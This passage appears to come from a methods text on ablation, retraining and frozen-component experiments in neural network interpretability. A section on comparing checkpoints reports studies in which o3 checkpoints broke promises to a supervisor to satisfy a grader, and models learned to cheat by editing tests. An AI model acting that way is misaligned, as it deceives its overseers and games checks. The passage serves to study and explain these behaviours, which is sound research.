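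The evidence beyond this circuit is weaker. Across four kinds of primary head and three forms of prompt, growth in ablation effect correlated positively with measured repair in 11 of 12 held-out instances. But the average rank correlation was only 0.12, which is little help in deciding whether a particular head is a backup. In eight other models, the researchers removed four induction heads along with ten heads chosen by growth in ablation effect. This did more damage in every model than removing the same four with ten random heads, but in three models, choosing the ten by ordinary single ablation did more damage still. The method also requires a primary set identified by other means.

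### Graded ablation

Removing a component shows the rest of the model in only two states, with the component and without it. In the example, B might switch on only when A is gone, or it might always make up whatever A fails to supply. Both possibilities give the same results in all four rows of the first table, so single and joint removals can't distinguish them, but turning A down gradually can.

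| A's output | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B's output if it switches on | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| B's output if it responds in proportion | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, ran this kind of test on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The models had to judge whether a statement was true or false, and each statement had a partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. Suppose a component has one value on a statement and another on its partner. Let m be the midpoint of the two, and Δ the partner's value minus the statement's own. Setting the component to any value v then gives a *dose* of

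λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

A dose of 1 is the component's normal value, −1 is the partner's value, and 0 is the midpoint, which carries no information about which statement the model is reading. Every standard ablation is a dose on this scale. The invented component from earlier outputs 9 or 11. On an input where it outputs 11, mean ablation gives a dose of 0, resampling gives 1 or −1 depending on the draw, and zero ablation gives −10, which is far outside the range of real inputs.

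In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues set these core neurons to a series of doses and measured how much each of 81 later directions, mostly single neurons, contributed to the right verdict. They describe the contribution with a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the contribution at a dose of 0, and γ is the slope. A direction with a negative slope is a *counterweight*, since it contributes more as the core's signal weakens. One with a positive slope is a *relay*. For one counterweight neuron in Gemma-2-9B, the fitted line gives an average contribution of about −0.94 in the intact model, −0.22 at a dose of 0 and +0.51 at a dose of −1. The neuron opposes the right verdict both in the intact model and at a dose of 0, but less at 0 because the signal it responds to has shrunk. An ordinary ablation would still record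 the rise from −0.94 to −0.22 as compensation.

The slope differed reliably from zero for 68 of the 81 directions, 52 of them counterweights. These directions therefore respond to the core, but the slope alone doesn't show the shape of the response. For that, the researchers ran doses of ½ and −½ after fitting the lines. The lines predicted the new responses with a median error of 9% of a direction's range. A curve with a quadratic term fitted the new points better, so the responses bend slightly, and beyond −1 they level off. The results are still evidence against the idea that a typical direction stays at rest until the signal has almost gone and then jumps. However, they are averages over hundreds of prompts, and many sudden jumps at different thresholds would also average out to a smooth line.

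Ahmad and colleagues conclude that apparent self-repair is the release of a coupling already active in the intact model. In GPT-2 small's name-completion circuit, seven of the ten heads their intervention could reach responded linearly, all with negative slopes. The steepest slope, seven times the next, belongs to a head already known to suppress whatever the model is about to predict. Another head's response was clearly curved but became almost straight when the researchers also controlled a head it partly depended on, so a curved response alone does not prove that a component switches on.

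### Where the two accounts agree and conflict

In both accounts, the effect of removing one component can understate its importance, and the contributions of later components change with the strength of the earlier signal. The accounts conflict over what those later components were doing before the ablation. Gong and colleagues describe dormant backups that become active after a failure, while Ahmad and colleagues describe a fixed response that was already present before the ablation and did not change.

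The co-ablation study's measurements mostly support a fixed response. When its researchers turned the name-movers down in four equal steps, the average effect of removing a backup head rose almost linearly, from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. The backups were also already active in the intact model, where together they directly added 0.57 to the score. After the name-movers were removed, they added 1.68. Over the same ablation, the combined direct contribution of the circuit's other 133 heads rose slightly more, from −0.77 to +0.39. About half of the compensation from attention heads therefore came from heads that were not documented backups and that had, on balance, lowered the right answer's score in the intact model.

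The studies report different results for at least one head, the sixth in layer 10, but they may not contradict each other because they used different interventions and measures. Gong and colleagues removed three name-movers and measured what the head itself wrote. Its direct contribution rose from 0.07 to 0.21, and they present it as a typical dormant backup. Ahmad and colleagues changed the values of two name-movers and measured the head's total effect. They found a slope too close to zero to distinguish from no response, although all ten heads passed when they used a different reference.

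Ahmad and colleagues accept that their results don't rule out a true switch, a component that has almost no coupling at first and activates only under ablation. Gong and colleagues prove that a backup and a useless component can have the same activation, the same gradient and the same single-ablation effect in an intact model. A small change to A would reveal a proportional backup, but only a large one would reveal a switch.

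Conditional co-ablation works as a search method under either account, because it depends only on a component's effect growing when S is removed. But it can miss counterweights. If a component's opposition disappears without S, the size of its ablation effect shrinks too, and the component falls to the bottom of the ranking.

### Removing unimportant parts in any combination

A joint removal can also miss effects that single removals find, the reverse of the example of A and B. Suppose one component adds 3 to the score and another subtracts 3. Removing either one changes the score by 3, but removing both leaves it unchanged, so a joint test would class them as unimportant.

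This is one reason *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) sets a strict standard for parameter decomposition. The method splits a model's weight matrices into many simple pieces that add up to the original, and trains a second network to estimate which pieces each input needs. The standard is that removing the other pieces, wholly or partly and in any combination, should not change the output.

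A weaker standard would require only that the output survive when all the unneeded pieces are removed at once, but this would accept a useless decomposition. Someone could invent one piece for each training input, built to reproduce the model's output on that input alone. Each piece would pass the test by itself, but the set would be a lookup table that explains nothing about how the model works. The stricter standard requires the output to survive when any combination of the unneeded pieces is removed. The invented pieces would generally fail, because leaving in some of those built for other inputs would change the output. The stricter standard also lets researchers combine explanations. If one set of pieces explains the output on one input and another set explains it on a second, the two sets together should work for both.

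Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a language model with 67 million weights into about 10,000 active pieces, of which an average token position needed 205. The unneeded pieces can be combined in too many ways to test them all, so the researchers trained the decomposition on random combinations and on the most damaging ones they could find. They searched for the damaging combinations with gradient ascent, repeatedly changing the amount kept of each unneeded piece in whichever direction damaged the output most.

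Random removals raised the model's loss only from 2.71 to 2.84. The removals found by the search did far more harm as it ran longer, with the KL divergence, which measures how much the output probabilities differ from the original model's, rising from 0.83 after 20 steps to 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. Removing some combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces therefore changes the output drastically, though random sampling would have given little sign of it.

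Complete robustness may be too strict a requirement, because a search can find many pieces that each do almost nothing but whose tiny amounts of interference add up. Bushnaq and colleagues have no firm threshold, but they suggest requiring robustness to the removals someone might realistically make, on the inputs that matter to that person.

### Choosing between single, joint and graded ablation

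The choice depends on the claim that the experiment has to support.

| Claim | Ablation required |
|---|---|
| The finished model needs C | Single removal, if the effect is large and exceeds that of matched controls |
| C plays no part in the behaviour | Single removal, then joint removal with the components that could replace C |
| Nothing outside this set matters | Removal of many combinations from outside the set, including the worst that a search can find |
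| B switches on when A is gone | Graded ablation of A, with B's contribution measured at each step |

A single removal comes first because it takes little compute. If its effect is much smaller than the component's direct effect, something else is making up the difference, and a joint removal is needed before anyone concludes that the component is unimportant. A joint removal is also needed if both effects are small, because the component may still be a backup. A graded test needs several settings between the intact value and full removal, all within the range the component takes on real inputs. Researchers should also plot the results for single components and single prompts, because averaging abrupt changes that occur at different settings can produce a straight line.

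## Training again without the component

The second necessity test trains a new model that never has the component, which measures T in the four-cell design. The rest of the model can adapt far more than it can after removal, because it can learn another solution over the whole of training. Self-repair after removal has to rely on weights learned while the component was present.

The experimenter trains one model with the component and one without, and compares them throughout training and at the end, because final scores alone would not reveal a delay in learning.

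### What the two runs must share

Ideally, the two runs differ only in the component, but removing it often also changes the number of parameters, the compute, the random choices, or how well the training settings suit the model.

Extra parameters can improve a model regardless of what information passes through them. Moon and Brenner (2026) controlled for this in *Does a Prosody-Trained Representation Help Beyond Trainable Fusion?*. They gave a speech recogniser an extra signal describing pitch, loudness and similar features of the voice, and used small trainable modules to combine it with the output of a frozen speech model. One version had no modules and 10.93 million trainable weights. A second had the modules and the signal, which brought the total to 12.16 million. The control had as many trainable weights as the second version, but its signal was set to zero throughout training and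 testing.

On three collections of recordings, the modules alone lowered the word error rate, roughly the percentage of words the recogniser gets wrong, by 0.71 to 1.45 points. Adding the real signal changed the rate by +0.07, −0.09 and 0.00 points, none of which differed reliably from zero. Comparing the full version with the one that had no modules would have made the gain from the modules look like an effect of the signal.

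Two models trained for the same number of steps can use different amounts of compute. In *The Cognitive Categorical Transformer*, Kari (2026) trained a language model with and without one module for 215,000 steps each, which took about 30 hours with the module and 13 without. This comparison shows what the module adds for a given number of weight updates. Training both models for the same number of hours would show whether the module is worth the extra training time, and might give a smaller effect, because the model without it could train for more steps.

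The two runs should also use the same examples in the same order and start from the same values for the weights they share. Using the same seed doesn't guarantee this. If a program draws all the starting weights from one stream of random numbers, deleting a component can change the starting values of every weight it creates afterwards. It is safer to copy the shared weights from one model to the other before training.

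Tuning is the easiest of these to overlook. A learning rate and other settings chosen for the full model may suit the reduced model badly, which would make T too large. Each version should get the same number of tuning trials.

### "Switched off" and "never present"

Setting a component's output to zero can leave part of the component active. In *The Gate Always Closes*, Farazi, Ramasinghe and colleagues (2026) added extra tokens to models that answer questions about images. These tokens carried information about how regions of the image relate to each other. After training, the researchers tested the models with the contents of the extra tokens set to zero, and again with those tokens removed. On questions about relations between objects, accuracy was 2 to 5 percentage points lower with the zeroed tokens than without them.

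The empty tokens still received about 40 times as much attention as expected by chance. Since the attention from each position adds up to one, attention to an empty token leaves less for the others. Farazi and colleagues therefore use the zeroed version to test whether the model uses the content, and the version without the tokens to test whether the pathway should exist.

The result also depends on when the experimenter switches the component off. Moon and Brenner took the recogniser that had trained with the voice signal and set the signal to zero without retraining. Its error rate rose by 4.85, 16.93 and 12.77 points on the three collections, although a recogniser trained with a zero signal from the start did just as well as the original. For the collection with the largest rise, with scores counted so that higher is better, R is 16.93, T is 0.09 and L is −16.84, which is the pattern of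 learned dependence.

Some of that R is probably spoofing, because the recogniser was never trained on a signal of zeros. Giving it the signal from a different recording, which is a more normal input, raised the error rate by only 0.42 to 1.06 points. That is still more than T on every collection. The trained recogniser uses the signal, but training would have produced an equally good recogniser without it.

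### One head, or three parameters

In the running example, removing Head 3 from the trained network did not show whether the head was a scaffold or dispensable. Singh and colleagues then trained the network again from the same starting weights, once for each of the eight layer-2 heads, with that head active and the other seven ablated throughout training. Every head learned the task on its own and reached the same near-perfect training accuracy as the full network, but the sudden drop in the loss came later than in the full network.

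Seven of these eight runs had no Head 3, so the network doesn't need that head to learn the task or for its final accuracy. The behaviour formed later without the spare heads, but each run removed seven heads at once, so the delay can't be attributed to any one of them.

Head 3 learned fastest alone and emerged first in the full network. The order in which the other heads emerged did not match how fast they learned alone. Head 1 emerged second in the full network but was the third slowest alone. Singh and colleagues suggest that Head 3 may have helped Head 1 to develop sooner. If so, training each head alone shows what it can learn, but not why it developed as it did alongside the others. The order may also depend on the starting weights, which were the same in every run.

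Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, restricted training much more severely and found no delay. They used a simplified two-layer transformer with one head per layer. They proved that training can change its weights in only 19 independent ways, however large the model is, if all weights start at zero, each step uses the average gradient over all possible data, and the data have no preferred direction. Each kind of change has its own number to track it, which they call a pseudo-parameter.

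Only three of the 19 grew large in ordinary training, and together they make up an induction circuit: they attend to the previous item, match and copy. The researchers then trained the model with only these three free to change. The induction head emerged just as fast as before, or slightly faster, so in this model it did not need any simpler operation among the other 16 to develop first.

The two experiments may have given different results because they removed different kinds of components. The spare heads in the running example could do the same job as the head that remained, so removing them left fewer chances for training to find the solution early. The 16 pseudo-parameters controlled other operations. But the two models also differ in architecture, loss and data, so this explanation is a guess.

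Muşat and colleagues also proved that, when only the three are free to change, the time until the induction head emerges grows with the square of the input length. Two runs could therefore differ in timing because of their input lengths rather than the component.

### A tenfold disagreement between removal and retraining

Tian (2026), in *Beyond receptive fields*, ran both necessity tests on the same component and got very different results. The networks label every position in a long sequence, for example by which of two populations a stretch of DNA came from. They are convolutional, so each layer combines only nearby positions. The *receptive field*, the span of input that can reach one output through these layers, is 9 positions with one block of layers and 2,049 with all nine, in sequences of 4,096 positions.

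Removing the eight long-range blocks from the trained network lowered its accuracy on simulated genomes by 0.351, but a network trained without them was only 0.042 less accurate than the full one, so the first drop was 8.3 times the second. On real human DNA, the drops were 0.292 and 0.018, a ratio of 16.1.

Tian traced the gap to the normalisation layers, which rescale activations to a standard range. For an activation x at position t, such a layer computes

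z = γ(x − μ)/σ + β

Here μ and σ are a mean and a standard deviation, and γ and β are learned constants. If μ and σ are computed over the whole sequence, every output depends on every position, whatever the receptive field. Any single distant position has only about 0.00003 of the influence of x itself. But adding the same amount to every position raises μ by that amount and leaves z unchanged, so the influences of all positions must sum to zero. The other positions together therefore have as much influence as x, in the opposite direction.

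This route gives each position a summary of the whole sequence, roughly the share of positions that have each label. When labels come in long runs, that share is almost enough to solve the task. In one artificial version of the task, an ideal predictor that knew only the share was right 97.6% of the time, while one limited to 9 positions was right about 54.8%. A trained network with a receptive field of 9 and pooled normalisation reached 96.7% accuracy.

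To test the explanation, Tian repeated both experiments with five normalisation schemes and kept everything else the same.

| Normalisation | Pooled along the sequence when the model runs | Fall on removal | Fall on retraining | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 0.425 | 0.374 | 1.1 |
| Per position | No | 0.437 | 0.374 | 1.2 |
| Batch | No (only in training) | 0.466 | 0.369 | 1.3 |
| Instance | Yes | 0.417 | 0.042 | 9.8 |
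| Group | Yes | 0.410 | 0.045 | 9.1 |

This is strong evidence that pooled normalisation causes the large gap. However, nearly all of the difference between schemes comes from retraining, and the removal column hardly changes. Removal could hardly have shown a difference, because it left accuracy close to chance under every scheme. A fall of 0.41 leaves accuracy of at most 0.59, where guessing gives 0.5.

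Tian's explanation is that removing the blocks also removes their normalisation layers, which are part of the route that carries the summary. But the remaining block has its own pooled normalisation. Its weights may never have learned to use the summary, because the later blocks did so instead. Shrinking each long-range convolution to a single position while keeping the normalisation would help distinguish between the two explanations.

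Removal also gave a misleading trend. In a second experiment, Tian cut fewer blocks and measured how much of the network's above-chance accuracy remained. As the task became harder, the remaining share fell from 0.79 to 0.28 after removal, but only from 0.97 to 0.90 after retraining. Since a network trained without those blocks kept most of that accuracy even on the hard tasks, the steep fall after removal does not show that harder tasks require more long-range processing.

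Tian notes that Hooker and colleagues found a similar disagreement in 2019, when they showed that retraining after deleting the inputs each method marks as important can overturn the ranking of those methods. Tian adds a specific cause that an experimenter can check by reading a layer's definition. The effect fades when labels switch often, because the summary then contains little information about any one position.

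### Two shares for one module

Kari reports both tests for a module called GT-Full. It links each token to its six nearest neighbours in a learned space and passes information along the links. Kari added this module and several others to GPT-2 small and measured perplexity, where lower is better. The full model reached 21.27, an ordinary GPT-2 small with the same number of fine-tuning steps reached 24.19, and a model trained with everything except GT-Full reached 23.72. The module's share of the improvement is

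(23.72 − 21.27) / (24.19 − 21.27) = 2.45 / 2.92 = 84%

The evaluation-only share comes from switching modules off in a trained model. Switching off GT-Full raised perplexity from 23.22 to 26.26, and switching off all the added modules raised it to 26.54, so the share is 3.04/3.32, or 91.6%.

The two percentages are shares of different totals, although they look close. The retraining share is measured against a separately trained GPT-2, and the evaluation-only share against a damaged version of the full model. The checkpoints also differ, because Kari ran the evaluation-only test before the last phase of training. She ran it on a sample of the validation text.

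In Kari's figures, perplexity just before the last phase was 22.67 with GT-Full and 23.79 in the run without it, a difference of 1.12. Removing the module from the trained model at that stage raised perplexity by 3.04, nearly three times as much. The ratio is approximate because the validation samples were different, but the two tests' results differ by far more than 84% and 91.6% do.

The retraining share also includes an effect that GT-Full had only in combination with another component. In the last phase, Kari switched on a component that uses each layer to predict the one below. It lowered perplexity by 1.40 in the full model but by only 0.07 in the model without GT-Full. The difference, 1.33, makes up more than half of the 2.45. The second component may need GT-Full, or its settings may have suited the reduced model poorly because Kari had tuned them with GT-Full present.

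The comparison is also limited because the model without GT-Full was smaller, with about 224 million parameters against 306 million, and each result comes from one seed. Every run began from the published GPT-2 weights, although Kari calls the test retraining from scratch. The test therefore shows what GT-Full adds to a model that could already predict text, and the result might differ for a model trained from random weights.

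### Suppressing a structure without deleting it

An experimenter cannot leave out some structures before training because they are not separate modules. An induction head, for example, is an ordinary attention head that has learned a particular function, and deleting heads before training would also prevent them from learning other functions. The experimenter can instead keep the architecture and change the training objective so that the structure is less likely to form.

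In an early example, *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues studied language models that fill in missing words. Partway through training, some attention heads start to follow the grammatical links between words, and the models' grammatical abilities appear soon afterwards. To test the connection, the researchers added a term to the loss that discourages this attention pattern. They concluded that the grammatical abilities depend on the pattern. However, such a penalty competes with the main loss, so it may harm more than the structure it targets.

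Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, removed the incentive to copy instead of adding a penalty. They left out the loss at any token that an induction head could predict. When a pair of adjacent tokens repeats a pair from earlier in the text, the second token of the repeat doesn't count towards the loss. The model still receives every token as input. This excluded 31.7% of the 41.7 billion training tokens from the loss.

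Excluding so many tokens might harm the model just by reducing the amount of training. The researchers therefore trained a control for the first 5,000 steps, excluding the same number of tokens but choosing them at random. At that point, the control could continue a repeated string of random tokens 93.5% of the time, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for the model with copying suppressed. The number of excluded tokens therefore hardly contributed to the drop, which came from the choice of tokens.

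The researchers mainly wanted to know whether other forms of in-context learning would still develop. They used 34 tasks in which the model has to produce something new, such as giving "Cairo" for Egypt after seeing other countries paired with their capitals. In some tasks, the right answer often appears among the examples by chance, so they also ran a version that excluded such cases.

| Measure at the end of training, 1-billion-weight models | Ordinary training | Copying suppressed |
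|---|---|---|
| Heads that ever showed strong induction-style attention, out of 128 | 12 | 1 |
| Mean accuracy on the 34 tasks | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| Mean accuracy when the answer is not among the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% |

The ability also appeared at about the same time in both models, so these tasks do not require the sudden formation of many strong induction heads. In large models, Olsson and colleagues had mainly correlational evidence connecting induction heads to in-context learning, and this experiment weakens the case for that connection on tasks that copying can't solve. Their measure of in-context learning, the difference in loss between a late and an early token, got worse when copying was suppressed even though accuracy on the tasks held up, so it seems mostly to track copying.

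The suppression was incomplete, and a few weak induction heads may have been enough to help. Şahin and colleagues suggest that these heads persist partly because previous-token heads have other uses, such as joining the pieces of a word, and later heads can use their output even without a reward for copying. When the researchers inserted the output of a layer with trained previous-token heads into an untrained model, the highest induction-style attention score rose from 0.076 to 0.122.

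A stricter mask also excluded near-repeats, such as the same word with and without a leading space, and left out 52.5% of the tokens. When the answer was absent from the examples, the model trained with this mask did better than the ordinary one on 16 of the 26 tasks that showed a clear difference. On the standard version of the tasks, it did better on only 7 of 24. The stricter mask also removes useful training signal, so it is hard to interpret the results where this model did worse.

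When the right answer isn't in the examples, a model that tends to copy will often pick a wrong one from them. This training discourages such copying. The higher score of 22.1% reflects that, and doesn't mean that suppressing copying improves in-context learning in general.

### Removing a direction only during fine-tuning

Retraining a large model to test one component is usually too expensive. A cheaper option is to remove a direction in activation space only while the model is being fine-tuned, a method that Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025 as *concept ablation fine-tuning*. The steps are:

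1. Find a direction d, of length 1, that seems to represent the unwanted concept.
2. In every forward pass of fine-tuning, subtract the part of the activation h that lies along d, which leaves h′.
3. Update the weights as usual.
4. Switch the ablation off and test the model.

The subtraction also changes the gradient. If g is the gradient with respect to h′, the gradient with respect to h is g − (g · d)d, which has no part along d. Fine-tuning therefore gets no signal through that point to strengthen or weaken the concept. Because the direction formed in pretraining, the test is narrower than full retraining and shows only whether fine-tuning can produce the behaviour without the direction.

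In *Learning from Negative Examples*, insecure code-writing stayed at 88% when the component was removed at run time and fell to 0% when it was removed during fine-tuning. The author attributes this to redundant pathways, but that is not the only explanation that fits these numbers.

The result may be due to the fine-tuning data, with the ablation adding little or nothing. In another of the paper's experiments, training on extra secure code without ablation gave a rate of 10.0%, below the 16.7% of the model before any fine-tuning. The paper reports no run that repeated the successful fine-tuning with the features left on.

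It is also possible that the four features never drove the behaviour. Holding them at zero had no effect, and neither did making them two or five times stronger. Redundancy doesn't readily explain why amplification had no effect, though it can explain why removal had none. Also, according to the paper, the behavioural experiments used Llama-3.2-3B while the features came from Gemma-2-2B, and features found in one model do not automatically correspond to anything in another.

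General damage to the model is a less likely explanation. A model that could no longer write working code would also stop writing insecure code, but the paper reports only a modest drop in score on a standard coding test.

The author presents the fine-tuning as a way to correct a habit that the model already had. Removing a habit is different from preventing it, so testing whether the features were needed for the habit to form would require ablating them during the original fine-tuning on insecure code. The author also doesn't report whether the features were still at zero when he or she measured the 0%. If they were, the result belongs in the cell S(without, without), and if not, in S(without, with).

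Two extra runs would settle much of this. Both would start from the same model and use the same data and number of steps, but one would hold no features at zero and the other would hold four random features of similar strength at zero. If the rate also falls to 0% with no ablation, the data explain the result. If it stays high with no ablation but falls just as far with the random features, the disturbance from ablation explains it. The chosen features explain the result only if the rate stays high in both extra runs.

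### Comparing checkpoints from one run

Researchers who can't repeat a training run sometimes compare checkpoints from the existing one. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) compared four checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. In this run, an automated grader scored the model's outputs, and training made high-scoring outputs more likely. They tested whether the model acted more and more during training on what it believed the grader rewards, even against the wishes of its users or developers.

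For one test, the researchers took an early and a late checkpoint and fine-tuned two copies of each, one on each of two sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and a company leadership that wants honesty. The other set swapped what the two favoured. Each copy was then given a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and breaking the promise was the way to succeed.

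| Checkpoint | Broke the promise: grader rewards completion | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 |

Each row is a controlled experiment, because the two copies differ only in the documents they trained on. The late row is good evidence that beliefs about the grader affect what that checkpoint does. The claim that reinforcement learning increased this effect rests on the difference between the rows, which is much weaker evidence because the late checkpoint has had more of every kind of training in the run. It may also be more skilled, reason for longer, or absorb new documents more easily. A retraining ablation would hold the amount of training fixed and change one part of it.

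Højmark and colleagues examined several of these alternatives and concluded that none adequately explains the change. Their best evidence comes from a larger set of coding-style tests on all four checkpoints. The grader's influence grew relative to that of users, company leadership and a fictional European law. The results changed much less when the documents set two of the other parties against each other. If the model had merely become better at absorbing documents, the gap should have grown in those cases too. These tests don't show which part of the training was responsible, and the researchers acknowledge that a single run may not be typical.

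They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. On one measure of coding style, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the version that cheats. In Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 to 15 points. Finding the same change in two more models makes a coincidence less likely, but this again compares models before and after extra training. It lacks a control model that had the same amount of reinforcement learning on the same tasks but couldn't edit the test files.

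A laboratory could run a similar control for o3 without repeating all of the training. It could start two branches from the early checkpoint and train both for the same number of steps on the same tasks, changing only how the grader assigns scores. If the gap widened in only one branch, the scoring would be the cause. If it widened equally in both, the cause would have to be something the branches share, such as the tasks or the extra training itself.

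## Freezing a component at its random starting values

Freezing a component at its random starting values stops it from learning but keeps its size, its connections and the signal that passes through it, all of which are lost when a model is trained without the component. Gradients still pass back through the frozen component, so earlier parts of the model can learn to use whatever its random weights do.

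Setting the gradients of the frozen weights to zero may not keep the weights fixed, because many training programs also apply weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, whatever its gradient. It is safer to leave the frozen weights out of the update and to check after training that they still equal their saved starting values.

### Comparing three training runs

The full comparison has three arms: a model in which the component learns, one in which it stays at its starting values, and one without it. T, the fall in score on retraining without the component, then splits into two parts:

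T = (trained − frozen) + (frozen − absent)

Trained − frozen is the gain from training the component, and frozen − absent is the gain from including it untrained. The scores below are invented, and higher is better.

| Trained | Frozen | Absent | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 93 | 21 | The component has to be present but doesn't have to learn |
| 95 | 22 | 21 | An untrained component is not enough |
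| 95 | 60 | 21 | Presence gives part of the benefit and learning gives the rest |
| 95 | 94 | 94 | The component is dispensable |
| 95 | 40 | 70 | Random weights do harm, so trained − frozen overstates the component's value |
| 70 | 68 | 95 | The component does harm whether or not it learns |

A low frozen score is weaker evidence than a high one, because the random weights may simply have been badly scaled or too few.

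Aquino-Michaels (2026), in *Routing Absorption in Sparse Attention*, ran all three arms on a gate, a small module that controls which earlier positions attention can use. Such gates are meant to reduce computation, so some loss of quality is expected. In a language model with 31 million weights, perplexity was 37.32 without a gate, 48.73 with a learned gate and 49.83 with a frozen random one, which is the pattern in the last row of the table. The random gate added 12.51 points of perplexity, and training the gate removed only 1.10 of them.

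The gate could learn much more than this. When Aquino-Michaels froze the rest of the model and trained only the gate, perplexity reached 37.29, compared with 46.86 for a random gate. In ordinary training, the rest of the model apparently adapts to whatever gate it has, so a good gate helps less. In an experiment on Qwen3-1.7B, a larger model with 28 layers, the gap between learned and random gates shrank as more layers could adapt their attention weights, which supports this explanation.

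| Layers able to adapt | Perplexity, learned gates | Perplexity, random gates | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.71 | 42.26 | 31.55 |
| 2 | 10.13 | 23.07 | 12.94 |
| 4 | 10.03 | 21.04 | 11.01 |
| 8 | 10.48 | 17.40 | 6.92 |

The result of a frozen-component control depends on which other parts of the model can learn. A good score with a frozen component may mean that the random weights are useful, or that the rest of the model has learned to work around them. Comparing this model with a version that lacks the component helps to tell these apart.

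### Freezing queries and keys, or MLPs

Dong and colleagues applied this kind of control to the main parts of a transformer. Let h be a matrix with one column of activations for each token position. Their standard model computes:

- Q = W_Q h and K = W_K h
- attention(h) = W_V h · softmax(QᵀK / √n)
- MLP(h) = W_D (φ(W_G h) ⊙ W_U h)

Here n is the length of each query, and softmax turns the scores for each position into positive weights that add up to one. φ is a simple nonlinear function, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The researchers compared this model with three variants:

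- *Frozen-QK* keeps W_Q and W_K at their random starting values.
- *Frozen-MLP* keeps W_D, W_G and W_U at theirs.
- *MixiT* replaces the softmax term with a fixed random matrix, so that attention(h) = W_V h (I + W_M − W̄_M). The identity matrix I passes on each token's own content, and W_M mixes in content from other positions. W̄_M holds the column averages of W_M, and subtracting it makes the weights for each position add up to one.

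Two of the tasks require induction. In retrieval, the model sees up to 30 pairs of keys and values, then one of the keys, and has to give its value. In k-hop induction, it has to find the previous occurrence of a token, move to the token that followed it, and repeat this from the new token for up to 16 hops. Another task, memorisation, requires it to learn 262,144 random associations.

| Measure | Standard | Frozen-QK | Frozen-MLP | MixiT |
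|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-hop induction, accuracy | 99.99% | 96.73% | 99.89% | 48.58% |
| Retrieval, accuracy | 100% | 97.01% | 100% | 11.24% |
| Wikitext-103, log perplexity | 2.78 | 3.07 | – | 3.73 |
| Fineweb-edu, log perplexity | 3.05 | 3.16 | – | 4.08 |
| Memorisation, accuracy | 100% | 69% | 19% | 67% |
| Memorisation, bits per trainable weight | 2.98 | 2.25 | 1.13 | 2.18 |

Frozen-QK solves both induction tasks almost as well as the standard model. On retrieval, it forms the same two-step induction circuit as the network in the running example. One of that circuit's five computations is matching query to key, so that step doesn't require learned query and key weights. Learning those weights still helps on harder versions of the task. As the number of pairs grew, Frozen-QK's accuracy fell sooner than the standard model's.

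MixiT does no better on retrieval than guessing at random among the values in the input. With m pairs in the input, such a guess is right 1/m of the time, which averages about 13% over m from 1 to 30.

In language modelling, log perplexity makes Frozen-QK look closer to the standard model than it is. On Wikitext, ordinary perplexity rises by about a third, from 16.1 for the standard model to 21.5 for Frozen-QK. On Fineweb-edu, a collection of educational web text, it rises by about 12%.

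On some other tasks, even MixiT did at least as well as the standard model. Both reached 100% on modular addition (adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number). MixiT scored higher at judging whether a review is positive, with 92.56% against 90.55%.

Dong and colleagues did not train versions with no attention or no MLPs for comparison. Frozen-MLP's perfect retrieval score therefore shows that the MLPs did not need training, but not whether the model needed them at all. The network in the running example solves a similar task without MLPs, so retrieval probably doesn't require them.

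For memorisation, the paper's text and its table disagree. In the text, Dong and colleagues attribute 1.13 bits per weight to Frozen-QK and 2.25 to Frozen-MLP, while the table has these figures the other way round. Each association takes 9 bits, so the measure is

bits per weight = 9 × 262,144 × accuracy / trainable weights

Frozen-MLP has 394,880 trainable weights and an accuracy of 19%, which gives 1.14, or 1.13 allowing for rounding. Frozen-QK has 724,352 trainable weights and an accuracy of 69%, which gives 2.25. The table is therefore right, and freezing the MLPs damages memorisation by far the most.

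The standard model's 2.98 bits may understate its capacity. It memorised every association, so no model of its size could score higher on this task.

### Freezing weights does not freeze a function

A head with random query and key weights can find a match because its attention pattern depends on its input as well as its weights. In Frozen-QK, the embeddings, value weights and MLPs all learn, so they can change the input that the frozen weights receive.

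An invented example shows how this could work. Let x be the activation at the query position and y the activation at a position it might attend to. Apart from scaling and position encoding, the attention score is xᵀRy, where R = W_QᵀW_K stays fixed. Suppose image A is the vector (1, 0), image B is (0, 1), and R happens to swap a vector's two entries. The query is A, and the head should attend to the label that came after A. A previous-token head in the layer below writes a vector at each label to record which image came before it.

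| Vector written after A | Vector written after B | Score of the label after A | Score of the label after B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |

With the same R, the frozen head attends to the wrong label if the previous-token head copies the images unchanged, and to the right label if the previous-token head learns to write the swapped vectors. In the second case, the learning happens in the value weights of the previous-token head instead of the query and key weights of the frozen head.

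Frozen-QK's success therefore doesn't show that induction works with a random attention pattern, because the pattern has changed during training.

An earlier experiment shows the same thing. Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, froze both layers of a randomly initialised transformer. They trained only the embeddings, which turn tokens and positions into vectors, and the output layer, which turns the final activations into a prediction. They then trained these parts separately. The figures are median accuracies over ten random restarts.

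| Parts that learn | Retrieval | Decimal addition | Parenthesis balancing | Modular addition (new cases) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output layer only | 17.7% | 27.3% | 92.3% | 0.4% |
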